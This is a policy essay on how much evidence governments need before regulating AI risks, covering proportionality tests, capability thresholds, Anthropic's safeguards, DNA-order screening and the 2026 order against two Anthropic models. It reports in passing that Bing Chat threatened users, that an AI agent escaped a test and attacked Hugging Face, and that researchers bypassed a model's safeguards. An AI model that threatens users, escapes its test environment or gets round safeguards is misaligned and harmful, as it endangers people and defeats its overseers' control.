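A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the 2025 campaign showed that AI could carry out most of the work in a real spying operation, regardless of how many other attempts failed. The ransomware paper gave a percentage covering thousands of attacks but didn't document AI's role in any of them, so it was less useful than one well-documented case.

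Showing that a harm is possible is sometimes enough to justify action. When a tester gets a dangerous answer from a model, the developer can fix the safeguard that failed without first estimating how many lives the fix would save. The company that hired Relman added some protections after his tests, though he thought they were insufficient. An incident also gives an analyst reason to add a new route to the threat model. The analyst then needs other evidence to estimate how likely that route is, because a case that made the news for being unusual doesn't show its probability.

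## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

One bad answer is enough evidence for a chatbot's maker to fix a failed safeguard, but a government that wants to delay a model's release needs more, and people disagree about how much more. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful models, saying that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts for advice.

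*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma", a term taken from an international report on AI safety. A government that acts early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits, it may be unprepared for a danger or too late to reduce it at all.

### The argument for letting evidence lead

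The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Restrictions have costs. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, as Anthropic points out. A filter that blocked every question about toxins would get in the way of such work.
2. A restriction does little good if it misses the step that holds attackers back. If they know enough already but can't get the materials, it would be better to check who is buying the materials than to add another filter to chatbots. Such checks would also stop some attackers who don't use AI.
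3. False alarms use up credibility. Officials who restrict a harmless model will find it harder to win support when a dangerous one comes along.
4. Measurement shows which measures work. Without it, a government may keep a useless rule for years.
5. Therefore, before imposing a costly restriction, a government should have good evidence that the risk is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

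The premises are plausible, but the conclusion applies only to costly restrictions. It doesn't imply that governments should do nothing in the meantime, and Bommasani and colleagues don't argue that they should. They advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk. Because the evidence about many of the worst risks is inconclusive, they also want governments to create ways of producing more evidence. Companies would publish more about their testing, outsiders would check the results, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Companies and users would also report harmful incidents.

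They also define evidence broadly, to include simulations, comparisons with past technologies and attempts to make a model misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

Others use marginal risk as a reason to wait. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Understanding how AI changes the risk of rare catastrophes could take decades.

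### The argument against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence makes governments neglect certain risks. The available evidence is a biased sample, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the cause.

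A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth, in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 28% per flight.

Developers hold much of the evidence, and they may have reasons not to collect it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that companies should avoid putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If a government restricts only those models whose developers have found a danger, it gives developers another reason not to look for one.

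Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and the final version three months later. They write that evidence grew during those months that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Finally, industries have demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress during a 1965 debate about tobacco to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with a very similar passage from a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047. In the fossil-fuel industry, ExxonMobil told the public that forecasts of global warming were speculative, while its own researchers were predicting the warming fairly accurately.

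Casper and colleagues also complain that a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, didn't disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. Several of them listed their company positions in a later article. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the four premises are true.

### How well the arguments hold up

The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. So the doctor who testified in 1965 was asking for evidence that already existed. A strict standard of evidence, applied honestly, would have justified much more than the one-line warning that appeared on cigarette packs in 1966.

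The evidence about AI and biological weapons, by contrast, really is mixed. The history of tobacco is a good reason to make companies share their research, as Bommasani and colleagues argue, but not a good reason to act without evidence.

The objection that governments can't wait for a catastrophe to prove the risk is harder to answer. A government that won't act until an AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people has decided to let the first one happen. Bommasani and colleagues can reply that predictions and experiments also count as evidence. That reply works for nuclear weapons, because physicists understand them well, but it works less well when the best experiment is too small to give a clear answer, as the Active Site trial was.

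However, the same point applies to every catastrophe anyone can imagine, including those that will never happen. A government can't guard against all of them, so it still needs evidence to decide which to take seriously.

Casper and colleagues have no real answer to the premise that a restriction can miss the step that matters. The less a government knows about where attackers get stuck, the more likely it is to restrict the wrong thing. But that ignorance is also a reason to investigate, and investigating is much less burdensome than restricting.

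### Gathering information needs less proof

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, limit what developers can do with their systems. Process rules limit how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, test them and report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly.

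An invented example shows how far apart the two standards can be. Suppose a model might have a dangerous ability that would cause $1 billion of harm, and a restriction costing $100 million would prevent $500 million of it. The restriction is worth imposing immediately only if there is more than a 20% chance that the model has the ability.

Now suppose a $2 million study could settle whether the danger is real before any harm happened. If it is, the government imposes the restriction and comes out $400 million ahead. The study is therefore worth paying for if the chance of danger is above 0.5%, compared with the 20% needed to justify the restriction. If the study would miss half of all real dangers, the threshold for paying for it rises to 1%. A government that thinks the chance is 10% should pay for the study and hold off on the restriction, unless the harm could come before the results do.

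Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. By their count, the only one the US had fully in place at the national level in February 2025 was an institute that tests AI. California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Process rules have drawbacks too. Paperwork is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one, and a government that collects reports needs staff who can understand them. Developers also worry that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is the purpose of collecting evidence. They also point out that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is a good answer for those companies but not for small ones, so the rules should apply only to the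 largest models. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several of the same measures, so the two sides disagree mainly about restrictions.

### Larger harms need less certainty

The 20% figure depends on the size of the harm. If the restriction still costs $100 million and still prevents half of the harm, the required certainty falls as the harm grows:

| Harm if the danger is real | The restriction is worth it if the chance of danger is above |
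|---|---|
| $400 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | 20% |
| $10 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% |

Acting also requires less certainty when nobody could stop the harm once it began. Suppose a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm a year. If it is a closed model that its maker would withdraw after a year, the second row applies. If it is an open-weight model that people would keep using for ten years, the third row applies, and a 2% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify the restriction before release.

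Early decisions can be hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses survived because so much already depended on the original design. But a badly designed law can last a long time too, so a restriction that is hard to reverse needs more evidence than a temporary one.

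A government that follows the table should expect many false alarms. If it restricts 50 models that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 49 of the restrictions will be unnecessary. That could still be the right policy, but officials should explain the odds in advance, or they will lose the credibility discussed in the third premise.

The table also becomes useless when the claimed harm is extremely large. If someone claims that a model could do $100 trillion of harm, the required chance falls to 0.0002%, and nobody can tell a chance that small from one a hundred times smaller. Anyone could then justify any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all estimates of the risk from human-level AI because there are no past data to check them against. Their objection is too strong for threats such as cyberattacks, where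 some records exist, but it holds for tiny probabilities. Before acting on one, a government should at least ask for a threat model and some evidence that AI helps at the hardest step.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This modest version rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

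A stronger version requires whoever introduces a new technology to show that it is safe before anyone may use it. But inaction can be dangerous too. Suppose that delaying a model by three months also delays a medicine that would save 10,000 lives a year. The delay would then lead to 2,500 deaths, which are as irreversible as deaths in an attack, even though nobody could name the victims. The strong version would therefore forbid the delay as well as the release, which might help an attacker.

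The principle is most useful when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's. If one option risks a pandemic and the other risks some lost revenue and dissatisfied customers, caution is clearly right even if the pandemic is unlikely. When both options could kill many people, the principle is not enough, and a government has to estimate and compare the risks.

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

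Anthropic faced such a decision in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them for any model that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that level of capability.

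The evidence was mixed. In Anthropic's planning trials, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no sign that Claude helped. Both groups in the pilot did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many assumed.

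Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, quote Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It added filters that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also added more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights.

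The filters needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Very little certainty is needed to justify a reversible measure with minor drawbacks against a potentially enormous harm, so the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A government would have needed a stronger case to ban the model.

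Later evidence, including the Active Site trial, has not settled whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick biology tests can no longer show that the risk is low but don't show that it is high.

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 tests had put Claude Opus 4 well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company had introduced the safeguards mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so this result doesn't mean they were a mistake.

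Starting early seems to have helped with later models. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that model probably did cross the threshold for helping novices. By then Anthropic had spent most of a year improving its filters, at what it considered a reasonable cost. WDBO (2026), an American radio station, reports that Anthropic also caught people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

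The decision did less to persuade others. Some companies added similar filters, but Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for industry-wide action. A company can act within its own business because it can't rule out a risk, but it is much harder to convince a competitor or a legislature on that basis.

The safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of anything they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, had staff read the most suspicious ones that weren't part of deliberate safety testing, and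 found no clearly concerning misuse.

Outsiders who read the May 2025 announcement could not have known about the gap, and independent auditors might have found it sooner. Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms in its February 2026 risk report. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low".

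## Matching the policy to the estimated risk

A government that has enough evidence to act must still decide how much to do. The same estimate of marginal risk may justify a rule that developers report accidents but not an order to take a model off the market. A policy is proportionate if its cost and severity fit the size, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm it addresses.

Courts in Germany, Canada and the EU use a proportionality test when they review laws that restrict people's rights. Applied to AI policy, it comes down to four questions:

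1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Preventing a biological attack is one, but protecting a company from its competitors isn't. The government should name the harm it wants to prevent and explain how AI could contribute to it.
2. Would it work? A filter on chatbots does little against attackers whose real problem is getting materials.
3. Is there a less costly way to get similar protection?
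4. Does it remove enough risk to justify its costs? The costs include the benefits people lose, such as useful research that a filter blocks.

A policy measure should have a satisfactory answer to all four questions. Officials need an estimate of marginal risk mainly for the last question, and they can often use the second to reject a bad measure without that estimate.

### Seven measures, from mild to severe

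| Measure | What would justify it | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A plausible way for models to do serious harm | Years of reports that changed nobody's decisions |
| Required testing | Signs that models are approaching a dangerous ability | Tests that can no longer tell models apart (replace them) |
| Safeguards on the model | Tests that cannot rule out the ability | Better tests that do rule it out |
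| Vetted access | Good evidence that the ability would help attackers, and legitimate users who need it | Defenders have fixed the weakness, or attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere |
| Controls on physical inputs | Attackers need something that only certain sellers supply | Attackers can easily make it or get it another way |
| Approval before release | Possible harm that is severe and hard to reverse, and developers' own checks that have proved unreliable | A long record in which reviewers found nothing the developers had missed |
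| Withdrawal | Strong evidence that a model in use adds serious harm that safeguards can't contain | The developer shows that a fix works |

The order is only rough, because the measures affect different people. For example, screening DNA orders costs DNA sellers a good deal but costs AI companies nothing. A government can skip the mild measures if the evidence already supports a severe one. The US government went as far as withdrawal in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

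Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could do the same, refusing models above the upper limit, requiring safeguards for those between the limits, and asking only for reports on those below the lower one.

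AI risk estimates are currently too rough to place a risk in one of the three zones. The two nuclear limits that separate the zones are a factor of 100 apart, while SaferAI's 90% range for one ransomware scenario ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of nearly 200. A range that wide could cover all three zones.

### Choosing between two measures

A rough estimate can be enough to choose between particular measures. In an invented example, analysts think there is a 10% chance that a model will add $500 million of harm next year and a 90% chance that it will add only $10 million, so the expected added harm is $59 million. Measure A would remove 40% of the harm and cost $5 million, while Measure B would remove 90% and cost $80 million.

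| Chance of the $500 million case | Expected added harm | Net gain from A | Net gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $59 million | $18.6 million | −$26.9 million |
| 20% | $108 million | $38.2 million | $17.2 million |
| 40% | $206 million | $77.4 million | $105.4 million |

At 10%, A is clearly better, and B would cost more than it saved. At 40%, B is better. At 20%, B would be better than doing nothing, but A gains more than twice as much. This is why the test includes a question about less costly alternatives.

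B becomes the better policy when the chance exceeds about 29%, so the government needs a good idea of whether the chance is above or below that, not an exact probability. Two experts who put the chance at 5% and 20% can both choose A even though their estimates differ by a factor of four.

The table compares averages, but a government might reasonably care more about the worst case. If the $500 million harm happens, A leaves $300 million of it and B leaves $50 million. Choosing B at 10% would be like buying insurance, because the government would give up $45.5 million on average to avoid a possible extra loss of $250 million. Koessler and colleagues treat how to handle such uncertainty as a value judgement, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safety measures should count.

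Lost benefits can also reverse the result. If A were a filter that also blocked $20 million worth of useful research, its net gain of $18.6 million at 10% would become a net loss of $1.4 million.

Now suppose a study could show which case is true before the government has to choose. If the harm is $500 million, the government picks B and gains $370 million. If it is $10 million, the government does nothing, since even A would cost $5 million to save $4 million. At the original 10% chance of the larger harm, the average gain with the study is $37 million, compared with $18.6 million from choosing A without it. The study is therefore worth up to $18.4 million. If the study took half the year, the government could use A in the meantime, and the study would be worth up to $9.2 million, assuming the harm and costs were spread evenly over the year.

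At 40% the study is worth more, up to $42.6 million, even though the case for acting is stronger. Without the study, the government would choose B and have a 60% chance of spending $80 million to prevent $9 million of harm. A study has value only if its findings could change which measure officials choose.

### Deciding before the model exists

A capability threshold lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable before a model is finished. The company commits in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a certain level of ability. If it waits until the model is finished, it will have already spent the money and set a launch date, and will be under pressure to accept more risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks.

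Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on how much computing power went into training a model. This is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for a closer look. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, which is closer to what people care about, but the estimates are unreliable. They therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold, and basing decisions mainly on the capability threshold. For example, if a government would accept at most $50 million of added harm a year, it would estimate how capable a model must be to add that much harm and set the capability threshold somewhat lower.

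Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify a higher one later. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Because the company has a launch date to meet, it would be better if outsiders set the limit and ran tests of their own. Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, which is sensible as long as somebody can correct them later.

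In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The evidence from hacking tests supports this kind of vetted access well. It is less clear whether OpenAI limited access because it had committed in advance to act at that threshold. It had announced a month earlier that it was rewriting the framework containing the threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was keeping an old promise or making a new one.

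### The new rules on ordering DNA

The biology tests give different results on how much AI helps, but they leave little doubt that the physical work is a serious obstacle. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy synthetic DNA, so checking orders is a good way to look for attackers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on screening these orders. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code), verify their customers, report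 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers' word that they complied. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the standards agency NIST will now verify the screening services. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

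It does well on most of the proportionality test. The aim is clear, and screening works the same way whether an attacker used a frontier model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so the case for it doesn't depend on an exact figure for uplift. Suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years, so the extra cost should be modest. A researcher's mistake could still be expensive, because violations can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal money, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

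Whether the policy would work is more doubtful. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises specialists' reactions collected by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but points out that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules on machines exclude those already in laboratories, that the policy applies only in the US, and that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. NIST also has a lot to do quickly and no assurance of funding.

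The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy may even help an attacker find such a supplier, because the government will publish a list of certified suppliers. Legitimate laboratories need that list, but an attacker could use it to find uncertified suppliers by elimination.

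*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes targets for 2030, set by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, that take this problem into account. More than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers should not be able to tell easily which providers might let an order through. Suppose that 80% of companies screen and that 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picks one company at random has a 28% chance of getting the order through. If he tries three, the chance that at least one fills it rises to 63%, but the chance that at least one catches him is 98%. Much therefore depends on what happens after an order is flagged, and the new policy sensibly sends flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. However, if the attacker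 knows which companies don't screen, he can order from one of them without being caught.

Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover every supplier to US and foreign customers. The major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, partly because they now compete with firms that don't screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that a national rule may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. Of all the measures before Congress, mandatory screening is perhaps the one whose cost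 is best justified by the evidence.

### Paying for defence

A government can also reduce risk without restricting anyone. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government money. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing the rest, mostly as credits for using their models, which presumably cost the companies less than the stated value.

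Funding the lab requires much weaker evidence about AI misuse than a restriction would, because better vaccines and earlier detection also help against natural outbreaks. If a pandemic has a 1% chance each year and would cost Britain £500 billion, the expected loss is £5 billion a year. The lab would repay the government's £100 million if it reduced one year's expected loss by 2%. It has yet to produce anything and might not achieve that, but the case for funding it doesn't depend on AI helping attackers. Gronvall similarly wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, and regards DNA screening as one of many tools.

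The wider British package also pays for evidence. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists another £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The £120 million could be cheap if the institute's tests keep governments from choosing the wrong measure even a few times. In the invented example, a single study was worth up to $42.6 million.

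### California's law and the EU code

SB 53, the California law that excludes risks from publicly accessible information, mostly uses the mildest measures. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law gives the state no power to block a release. This approach fits the evidence of 2025, which was strong enough to justify gathering information but left a lot of doubt about how much harm models would add.

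Its main weakness is that developers write the frameworks themselves and face penalties for breaking them, so a vague framework is safer for a company than a precise one. The penalty is also at most $1 million per violation, which would have little effect on a company with billions in sales.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues quote the Act's requirement that measures for managing these risks "shall be proportionate to the risks" and reflect their severity and probability.

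Under the final code, published by the European Commission in July 2025, a signatory must assess its model's risks, apply safeguards, and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's guidelines. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, much more than California's. A company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million.

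Signing the code commits a company to more work than SB 53 requires, so justifying it takes stronger evidence. Models have since taken over whole practice networks, which provides that evidence for cyberattacks, but the evidence on biological weapons still comes from tests that can't rule out the danger.

### Bills before Congress

The US has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its measures as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They may get some Republican help, but Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have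 to be reintroduced.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could face penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An emergency power is easier to justify than a permanent restriction, because it imposes little burden until the government uses it.

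However, the bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, an attack by an AI agent that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid punishing companies for finding problems in tests, which is a good aim, but an agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company does real harm.

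The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill on the oversight of frontier models. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. This matters a lot for proportionality, because replacing SB 53 with a weaker national rule would lower developers' costs by removing protection rather than by providing it less expensively.

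Two other proposals are stricter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Approval before release is easiest to justify for hacking ability, where the tests are clear and harm could follow within days, and would be harder to justify for every risk at once. It would do little about models that companies use only internally, unless the rule covered that use too.

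Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes furthest. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve a charter, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies also could not own both AI systems and AI infrastructure and would have to bargain with unions. These last two conditions address economic power and workers' rights more than catastrophes, so an estimate of marginal risk can't settle whether they are good policy.

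### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported a much more unusual measure, a request from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and communications security agency, that OpenAI and Anthropic suspend their cryptography research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only small teams working closely with the agency should do such research. The NSA made the request because of an unpublished discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, but said there was no immediate danger.

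The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and promptly told the government. They announced no pause and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks.

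The NSA's aim is legitimate, so the dispute is about whether a pause would work and what its downsides would be. The companies reasonably argue that other people will make the same discoveries, since open-weight models are only months behind on hacking. But the companies also have an interest in continuing, and a pause could be useful even if they are right. A delay of a few months would be valuable, but only if defenders used it to replace the weak protocols.

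A general pause would also have serious drawbacks at present. Organisations are replacing old encryption with methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and a pause could leave flaws like HAWK's undiscovered until the new methods are in wide use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), writes that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (code-breaking), unless AI breaks all the hard problems on which encryption depends.

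The narrower version of the request seems better. Small teams could continue the research, tell the owners of affected systems first, and withhold details until those owners had replaced the weak protocols. The secrecy should then end. On 2 December, US security agencies called for rapid upgrades, which would shorten the wait. But outsiders cannot finish the assessment without knowing which protocols are weak and how many systems use them.

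### Once anyone can download the model

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, filters, vetted access and withdrawal don't work on it, so a government's main remaining options are to control physical inputs, punish attackers and improve defences. The government therefore has to make its most important decision before the model is released.

Another company's open-weight model can also make the controls on a closed model ineffective. In the earlier example, B had a net gain of $105.4 million when the chance of the $500 million case was 40%. Suppose B is a vetted-access rule, and an equally capable open-weight model makes it useless halfway through the year. If harm and costs are spread evenly over the year, B removes only 45% of the year's harm, and its net gain falls to $12.7 million. If A is a check on a physical input, its net gain is still $77.4 million. A government that can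 run only one measure at a time would do best to use B for six months and then replace it with A, for a net gain of $91.4 million.

### Expiry and review dates

That switch from B to A will happen only if somebody has to reconsider B. An expiry date ends a measure unless the government renews it, while a review date only obliges someone to look at it again. Burdensome restrictions should usually expire, because the companies and researchers under them shouldn't have to prove their case repeatedly. Incident reporting and DNA screening are better suited to reviews, because a divided legislature could accidentally let a useful protection expire.

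The dates proposed so far vary widely. The DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI proposes reviewing the rules under a new law every two. Jayapal's charters would last ten years. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months. If the trend that the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 continued, models could do hacking tasks about 14 times as long after those 18 months as they can now. Fixed dates alone are too slow for rules on AI models, so events such as a serious incident, a model that solves every test, or the release of an equally capable open-weight model should also trigger a review.

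A review is also more useful if the government defines success in advance. Sentinel Bio's targets are a good model because they are measurable and because one of them is to keep genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. A review that counted only the dangerous orders suppliers caught would miss legitimate researchers who gave up on their orders because of delays.

Screening software may need updating far more often than any law. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study came out.

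## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, then let them return within three weeks. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call the order the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Part of the evidence is secret, so outsiders have to judge the order from what each side has said and what others could check.

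### What happened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models.

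The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence under export-control law before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US, could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

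Talks in Washington stalled. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the terms of Lutnick's letter lifting the controls: Anthropic would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved US organisations would get Mythos 5.

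### What each side claimed

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Officials feared large-scale attacks, especially on the financial system, and called the order a last resort.

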